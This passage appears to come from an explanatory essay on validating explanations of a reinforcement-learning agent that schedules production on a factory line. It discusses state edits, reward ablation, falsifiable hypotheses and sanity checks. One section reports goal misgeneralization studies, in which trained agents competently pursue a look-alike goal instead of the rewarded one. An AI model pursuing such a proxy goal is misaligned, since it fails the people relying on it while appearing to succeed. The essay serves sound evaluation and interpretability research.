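The criticality hypothesis predicts that each change makes product 8 more likely. If the agent responds to the first change but not the second, it has learned to respond to low stock but not to the ratio.

Developers can also run experiments on products missing from the record, such as product 3. In the simulator, they can give product 3 some orders and little stock, which also lifts the action mask, and see whether the agent makes it.

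These tests need little computing time, since one edit to each of the 103 recorded states takes 206 runs of a small network. Because the probabilities can saturate, developers should compare the network's scores instead. They can also let the simulation continue after the edit, which measures a different effect because one changed decision alters the states that follow. If more stock of product 8 delays a changeover by two lots, a test at a single decision could miss the delay.

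### Removing a reward term and retraining

Editing states shows which features influence a choice, but not which part of the reward produced that influence. To find out, developers can remove a reward term or change its weight, train new agents, and compare their behavior with that of agents trained on the original reward.

Baretz, Fieg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-assisted Neutrino Flavor Theory Design*, made such a comparison with an agent that constructs theories of neutrinos, very light particles whose masses the standard theory of particle physics does not explain. The agent changes a theory's particles and symmetries step by step. Its reward for a valid theory is

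$$R = c_1 R_\chi + c_2 R_p + c_3 R_{\mathbb{Z}}$$

The first term rewards agreement with measurements, and the second rewards few free parameters. The third rewards a high *order* $N$, the number of elements in one of the theory's symmetry groups. The agent could set $N$ anywhere from 2 to 10.

When the researchers left out the third term, about 90% of the good theories had order 3. With the term included, the agents found more theories above order 3, many of them of order 5. The direction of this change is predictable from the formula, but the concentration at order 5 is not, because the term keeps growing up to order 10. One possible reason for the concentration is that the researchers raised any reward above 0.1 to the maximum of 1, so a theory already above that threshold gained nothing from a higher order.

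The factory's training sequence already contains part of this experiment. The setup weight was zero until the third training task, so developers could compare the network before and after that task. Because the later network has also had more training, they would need as a control a copy of the earlier network that trains for just as long with the weight still at zero. If the setup hypothesis is right, the control will make more changeovers. Removing the criticality penalties would be less informative, because an agent penalized mainly for changeovers has little reason to switch products until the mask stops it from making the same one. Halving or doubling a weight would keep both objectives in the reward.

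One agent per condition isn't enough, because training involves chance. Setup efforts among Müller and colleagues' ten agents with lots of 20 units ranged from 147 to 239. If one agent trained with the setup penalty had a setup effort of 160 and one trained without it had 220, the penalty might have had nothing to do with the difference. With three agents per condition, all three without the penalty would score higher than the other three by chance once in 20 experiments, and with five per condition, the equivalent result would occur once in 252. Baretz and colleagues trained five agents in the search described above and 20 in a larger one, where agents were more likely to settle on a single kind of theory. Each agent took about ten hours on one processor.

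Even a clear result shows only how the reward affects training, not why one agent made its choices. If agents trained without the setup penalty change products twice as often, the penalty causes training to produce agents that make long runs. This doesn't prove that the agent in the factory made 33 lots of product 5 in a row to avoid changeovers, because that agent is a different network and staying with one product carried little risk at the time. If the agent has separate value estimates for the reward terms, leaving one term out of the sum for a single decision is closer to a test of that agent's choice.

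A null result is also ambiguous. If agents trained without the factory's low-stock penalty behave no differently, the criticality penalty may have been enough on its own to produce the same behavior.

### Situations in which two goals conflict

An agent can earn a high reward in training while pursuing a goal that only coincides with the rewarded one. If the two goals later require different actions, the agent may competently pursue the wrong one, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on video games with PPO, the algorithm used for the factory agent, then changed the games so that the two goals required different actions.

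| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun: reach the coin | coin always at the right-hand end | coin anywhere | usually ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze: reach the cheese | cheese always in the upper right corner | cheese anywhere | went to the corner |
| Maze: reach the yellow line | only a yellow line | a red line and a yellow gem | chose the gem 89% of the time (102 trials) |
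| Keys and chests: open chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 different levels, but none of them separated running to the end from reaching the coin. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents learned to reach coins anywhere if the coin's position in training varied over the last 20% of the level. Varying the target's position helped less in the cheese maze, where the agent still relied on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

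These tests need a baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin, and found that even the agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end hit the visible coin somewhat more often. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the line-and-gem result in smaller mazes, where even an agent moving at random usually reached one of the objects in time.

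CoinRun shows that correct sign predictions can be weak evidence for a hypothesis. A developer could have predicted that the agent is more likely to move right when the coin is further to the right. In the training levels, this prediction and any similar one about reaching the coin would have matched the agent's behavior perfectly. The 25 matching signs in the factory attributions have the same weakness, because they also fit an agent that responds to low stock and not to criticality.

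In CoinRun, too, feature attributions could not have shown whether the coin affected the critic's estimates of future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates for 950 images with and without a coin, and found that the coin made no discernible difference at any point in a level. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the researchers computed attribution maps to help identify which features there raised them. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but they didn't rule out that the coin also mattered somewhat. The researchers also made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but the agent went straight through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The policy and the critic had thus learned different wrong goals, which is a problem for anyone who uses a PPO critic's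 estimates to explain the policy's choices.

### Why ordinary training allows the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that training for a high average reward can't rule out a look-alike goal if the situations that separate it from the rewarded goal, called *distinguishing* situations, are too rare. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of training situations is distinguishing, and the total reward in each situation lies between 0 and 1. An agent that perfectly pursues the look-alike goal loses no reward in the other situations and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training accepts any agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may accept this one.

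After deployment, the loss can be much larger. If distinguishing situations make up a share $\beta$ of the situations the agent then faces, and it loses more than $C$ in each, its average loss exceeds $\beta C$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.5$, an agent that seemed nearly perfect in training loses more than 0.45 on average. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

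Their remedy is to train the agent against an adversary that chooses the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If the worst shortfall is at most $\varepsilon$, then so is the shortfall in every situation, including the distinguishing ones. In grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly chosen situations pursued the wrong goal, while those trained with an approximate adversary did so less often but still sometimes failed.

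The factory agent was trained by the ordinary method, on six randomly drawn weeks. If low stock and high criticality nearly always favored the same product in those weeks, the agent lost little reward by learning only about stock. An adversary could find weeks in which the two favor different products. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is right in such rare situations, and the factory reward may not be, because criticality is only a stand-in for idle time.

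### Which wrong goal an agent learns

Developers cannot tell from reading the reward function which look-alike goal to test for. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this question with 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach one colored shape, and most then trained on a second. Brown and Young tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

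Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than color did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent followed color. Both studies used PPO and image-processing networks, so a developer could not have predicted the preference from the algorithm alone. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training sequence, but their general findings are based on patterns across many sequences.

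They also found that goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. Their model gives each color and shape a value, and training raises the values of the current goal's features until they add up to a fixed level. Suppose this level is 10 and the agent learns all features equally fast. Training on a red diamond gives "red" and "diamond" 5 each. Training on a red cross then starts from a total of 5, because "red" already has 5, and adds 2.5 each to "red" and "cross". The agent now values "diamond" at 5 and "cross" at 2.5, although it trained on the cross last. The full model allows the agent to learn some features faster than others. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the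 variation in preferences.

The factory agent also trained in stages, so preferences it learned when the reward did not penalize changeovers might persist in the final network. Mazes with colored shapes are very different from a production line, but this possibility is still a reason to test the setup hypothesis on the final agent rather than infer it from the final reward.

### Conflicting goals in the factory

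The obvious alternative to the criticality hypothesis is that the agent makes whichever product has the lowest stock, which can produce similar behavior. The earlier example of products A and B separates the two goals, but B's stock there would last only an hour, so there is good reason to make B anyway. A clearer test would give A six hours of stock and a need for 300 more units within a day, and B three hours of stock and a need for 30 more. If a lot of 50 makes A's stock last three hours longer, it lowers A's criticality by about 22, while a lot of B lowers B's by 10. The immediate penalties therefore favor A, but an agent that responds only to low stock would make B.

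Before using such a state as a test, developers should replay it in the simulator with each product as the first choice, because later changeovers could make B the better choice. They should also start from a third product that takes equal setup effort to change to either.

The long runs in the factory record fit both the setup hypothesis and a habit of repeating the last product. To distinguish them, developers can compare pairs of products with low and high setup efforts at the same stocks and demands. The setup penalty depends on which product follows which, so an agent that has learned it should change over more readily when the effort is low, while an agent that repeats out of habit would be equally reluctant whatever the effort.

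## What to conclude when a prediction fails

If the factory agent avoided easy changeovers as much as difficult ones, its developers could conclude that it had only learned to repeat itself. They could also keep the setup hypothesis and argue that the list of setup efforts was out of date, or that they had tested too few states. A failed prediction is informative only if the developers decided beforehand what would count as failure and can then find the cause.

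### Explanations that could turn out false

In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argued that researchers explaining neural networks rely too heavily on intuition, which has sometimes led to misleading conclusions. Their two main examples were saliency maps and studies of single neurons. They accepted intuition as a starting point but wanted researchers to turn it into clear hypotheses that a test could refute. For example, "The agent pays attention to product 8's stock" is hard to refute because almost any attribution to that input seems to fit. "The agent is less likely to make product 8 when its stock will last longer" is false if the probability stays the same or rises.

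Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar demand of language model research in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They argue that a claim about what causes a behavior should concern a component with a stable role, predict what happens when someone changes that component, and come with clear criteria for success and failure. Many explanations of language models don't meet this standard, because changing one internal feature often affects several behaviors or has different effects on similar inputs. Sign predictions for the factory agent do better on the first two requirements, because the input for product 8's stock always represents that stock, and the sign gives the expected direction of the effect of changing it. However, the factory study lacks clear criteria for failure.

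### The workflow and its three outcomes

Fischer and colleagues adapted a general workflow for businesses that Tchuente, Lonlac and Kamsu-Foguem published in 2024 as *A methodological and theoretical framework for implementing explainable artificial intelligence*. The original starts from a business question and ends with a robustness check and a review by domain experts, which the company should repeat regularly because conditions change. For trained agents, Fischer and colleagues set out five steps:

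1. Extract the trained network's weights, or find a substitute. Developers who know only the decision record and the network's dimensions can train a new network of the same shape, which should be more informative than a random forest but still noisy.
2. Write hypotheses from the reward function, domain knowledge and descriptive statistics.
3. Choose explanation methods, preferably of more than one kind.
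4. Compare the results with the hypotheses.
5. Carry out a *validity check*, which works like a traffic light.

| Light | Result of the comparison | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | the hypotheses match | present them to planners as the explanation, and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | they match in part | see whether domain knowledge and the statistics support the attributions; if so, revise the hypotheses and test again, preferably on new data |
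| Red | they don't match, even after rechecking | question the explanation method and try others; if the mismatch persists, consult the developers about a fault in the agent |

It makes sense to check the hypothesis and the explanation method before blaming the agent. But if developers make these checks only after a mismatch, they will find agreement too easily. An explanation method that returned signs at random would match a given prediction half the time. If developers tried a second such method after each mismatch, the chance of at least one match would rise to 75%, and with a third method to 88%. Developers can avoid this by choosing the methods in advance, reporting all the results and checking matches as carefully as mismatches.

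Fischer and colleagues also did not fully follow the workflow when a result did not match their hypotheses. DeepSHAP gave product 4's stock a plus sign in the second week, which is at best a yellow light, but they attributed it to the agent avoiding setups and reported that the week matched their hypotheses. They attributed the poor match with Input x Gradient to the agent having made only two products. Either explanation could be right, but they don't describe testing either one.

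### Finding the cause of a mismatch

The predicted minus sign for product 4's stock depends not only on the reward function but also on facts about the line, a correct derivation, an agent that learned what the reward favored, and a method and record good enough to reveal the sign. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early 20th century that physicists always test a hypothesis together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which one.

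The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it should be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also deviated, they again proposed an unknown planet, which they called Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained the deviation.

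Proposing both planets was reasonable because each proposal led to a new prediction that observers could check. Fischer and colleagues' account of product 4 also leads to a testable prediction. If stock merely built up while the agent continued a long run to avoid a setup, the plus sign should disappear once the last product is held fixed. Four tests can narrow down the cause further.

**The prediction may rest on a wrong assumption about the line.** It assumes that the agent could have chosen another product during its long run of product 4. If final assembly needed no more of any other product that week, the action mask left only product 4, and training did not reward the network for responding to stock in such states. Developers can check this in the final-assembly schedule without running the agent.

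**Checking the derivation.** Fischer and colleagues mention that most demand inputs were close to zero in the second week. If product 4's 24-hour demand was exactly zero, the reward function implied no sign for the immediate effect of its stock. At decisions with some demand, developers can run every possible sequence of the next six lots in the simulator, once with the recorded stock of product 4 and once with more. Three to five available products per decision give 729 to 15,625 sequences. If the advantage of starting with product 4 shrinks when its stock is larger, the minus sign was correct, at least over six lots. This calculation doesn't use the agent, so a fault in the agent can't affect the result.

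Such a simulation can also reveal details that a formula misses. Müller and colleagues point out that if final assembly needs 51 more units of a product, only one unit in the second lot of 50 is needed right away, and the other 49 are left over. The value of a lot therefore doesn't change smoothly with demand.

Developers keep the last product fixed, increase product 4's stock through the simulator, run the network again, and compare its scores for products 4 and 5. If product 4's score falls relative to product 5's, the network responds as predicted and the attribution was misleading.

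Repeating the attributions on several dozen new simulated weeks would test whether the plus sign came from a chance pattern in one week, in which case it should disappear. If it instead came from DeepSHAP failing to separate stock from the last product made, it should persist, because stock builds up during long runs in every week.

| Cause of the mismatch | Assumed facts true? | Simulation confirms minus sign? | Score falls with more stock? | Plus sign persists in new weeks? |
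|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong domain knowledge | no | – | – | – |
| Wrongly derived sign | yes | no | – | – |
| Unreliable method | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Too little data | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Faulty agent | yes | yes | no | either |

A dash means the result is no longer needed. Several causes can be present at once, so the developers should go through the tests again after correcting one.

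If the table suggests that the agent is at fault, replaying the week with product 5 in place of product 4 at the decisions in question will show how much reward the agent lost. A consistent loss confirms that it chose badly by the standard of its own reward. Training more agents with the same reward can then show whether the fault is specific to this network. If most of them share it, the training procedure is the likelier cause, and the agents may have learned a goal that only resembled the rewarded one. The order of the training tasks could also contribute. In the first task, Müller and colleagues' mask allowed only the three most urgent products, so the agent had little chance to practice rejecting well-stocked products until the second task.

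The agent may also pass every test and still make choices that planners consider wrong. In that case it has learned what the reward favors, but the reward does not capture what the company wants. The developers should change the reward, because retraining on the same one would probably lead to the same choices.

### Checking the explanation method itself

The tests above detect an unreliable method when its explanation disagrees with the result of an edit. Developers can also try a method on networks where they already know the answer. They could train a small network to imitate a simple scheduling rule in which more stock always counts against a product, then use edits to confirm that the network follows the rule. If DeepSHAP still gives product 4's stock a plus sign in the second week's states, the method is unsuitable for such data.

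When an analysis seems to confirm a prediction, it helps to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this comparison and collects cases in which feature attributions and other methods produced plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to a similar result in brain imaging. Researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while it lay in a scanner, and a standard analysis that did not correct for the large number of tests found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown.

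For the factory agent, developers could build 20 networks with the same structure and random weights, compute Input x Gradient attributions for the same recorded decisions, and count how many of the 26 predicted signs each one matches. The trained network matched 25. If $k$ of the $B$ random networks match at least as many, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With $B = 20$ and $k = 0$, this is $1/21$, or 0.048. Comparing against random networks is fairer than comparing against 26 coin tosses, because the random networks' signs are also related to each other.

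*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls random weights a low bar, and partly trained networks are a harder comparison. Even a network that clearly passes these comparisons may respond to low stock instead of criticality. The paper calls this problem *non-identifiability*, meaning several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. The conflict states described earlier could solve it, but more weeks of the same kind would not.

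### A setup hypothesis that could fail

The setup hypothesis allows the sign to reverse when another product is highly critical, so either a plus or a minus sign supports it unless someone checks the other products' criticality at each decision. Fischer and colleagues' DeepSHAP plots don't show that criticality, so they can't establish whether the hypothesis holds.

Fischer and colleagues also don't give a threshold for "highly critical". Any threshold low enough to make product 8 critical throughout their criticality example also makes product 5 critical throughout their setup example.

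An exception like this makes a successful prediction weaker evidence for the setup hypothesis. Under a rival hypothesis, the last product has no effect and the observed sign is random, with plus and minus equally likely. If the setup hypothesis gave a plus sign a probability of 95%, a plus would multiply its odds relative to the rival by 1.9, and a minus would divide them by 10. If it gave both signs equal probability, neither result would change the odds.

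A version that could fail might read as follows. In states where the action mask allows products 5 and 8 and no product except product 5 has a criticality above 0.5, changing the last product from 8 to 5 at least doubles the odds that the agent makes product 5. For each such state $s$, developers use the network's scores to calculate

$$\delta(s) = \ln \frac{\text{odds of product 5 if the station last made 5}}{\text{odds of product 5 if the station last made 8}}$$

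and average the results. Doubling the odds corresponds to an average of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The limit of 0.5 is only an illustration, chosen to be well below the lowest value in Fischer and colleagues' criticality example (0.716). Developers who know the setup weight could derive a better one from the reward function.

They also need a rule for interpreting the result. If the whole 95% confidence interval is above 0.69, the data support the hypothesis, and if it is all below 0.69, the hypothesis fails. If the interval includes 0.69, they need to simulate more weeks. Suppose they simulate 40 weeks, the average is 1.2, and the weekly averages have a standard deviation of 0.9. The standard error is then $0.9/\sqrt{40} = 0.14$ and the interval runs from 0.92 to 1.48, which supports the hypothesis. With an average of 0.3, the interval would run from 0.02 to 0.58. The effect would still be positive,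 as predicted, but the hypothesis would fail because the effect is too weak.

The exception can become a separate prediction about which product the agent makes. In states where the station last made product 5, whose criticality is zero, and product 8's criticality is above 1.1, the agent should make product 8 at least 80% of the time, provided no third product is more critical. The recorded changeover took place at 1.098, so a fair test of this prediction needs data from new weeks. If the agent usually stays with product 5, it gives setups more weight than the criticality hypothesis allows.

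Since the reward function does not imply the exception, developers can also calculate $\delta$ in states above the limit. A clearly negative average there would count as a failure, even though the original wording exempted those states.

### What the workflow lacks and why it is still useful

Fischer and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They have no precise rule for when a result deviates significantly from a hypothesis, and suggest developing one modeled on statistical tests. The closest thing they propose is an alert when an attribution falls outside its usual range. This might detect a sudden change, but it would not detect an agent that had always responded to stock in the wrong direction.

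They also say that they lack objective criteria for a good hypothesis, and they consider the ideal hypothesis partly a matter of opinion. How easily planners understand a hypothesis may be a matter of opinion, but whether any result could contradict it is much less subjective.

They also did not measure the fidelity of their explanations. The five decisions at which the rebuilt network differed from the original show how good the copy was, but not whether the attributions correctly describe it. Editing inputs would test the attributions, and would also address a limitation they concede, that their methods are mainly correlative.

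The paper also concedes that people prefer explanations that fit their existing view of the world, and recommends taking this into account when communicating with planners. This is a bigger problem for the workflow than the paper suggests, because the workflow also uses agreement with domain knowledge to decide whether an explanation is valid. If planners and developers share a mistaken belief about the line, the workflow will approve a method that happens to agree with it.

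Fischer and colleagues also call fixed random seeds a safe way to get fixed explanations, which is questionable. A fixed seed makes a result repeatable but hides how much it would otherwise vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead recommends reporting how findings change with the seed, the data and other choices in the analysis. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, and much of the factory study could reasonably count as exploratory. But Fischer and colleagues describe their explanations as validated and ready to present to planners, and those claims need stronger evidence.

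The best argument for the workflow is that it makes people write down what they expect. A planner who can't read an attribution plot can still point out that a changeover is easier than the developers think, or that nobody will need a product until Thursday. Written predictions also make odd results stand out. Without them, few people would have noticed anything strange about product 4's stock, or about demand for product 1 favoring product 8. Duhem's problem affects every test of a hypothesis, so it is not a special objection to this workflow.

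Fischer and colleagues found no fault in their agent, so their study doesn't show how well the workflow detects faults. Developers could test this by creating faults deliberately, for instance by swapping the stock inputs of products 5 and 8 in some copies of the network. Someone who doesn't know which copies are faulty would apply the workflow to all of them. Suppose one agent in ten was faulty, and 90% of sound agents and 60% of faulty ones got a green light. A green light would lower the probability of a fault only from 10% to about 7%. Any other result would raise it to about 31%, so the agent would still probably be sound.
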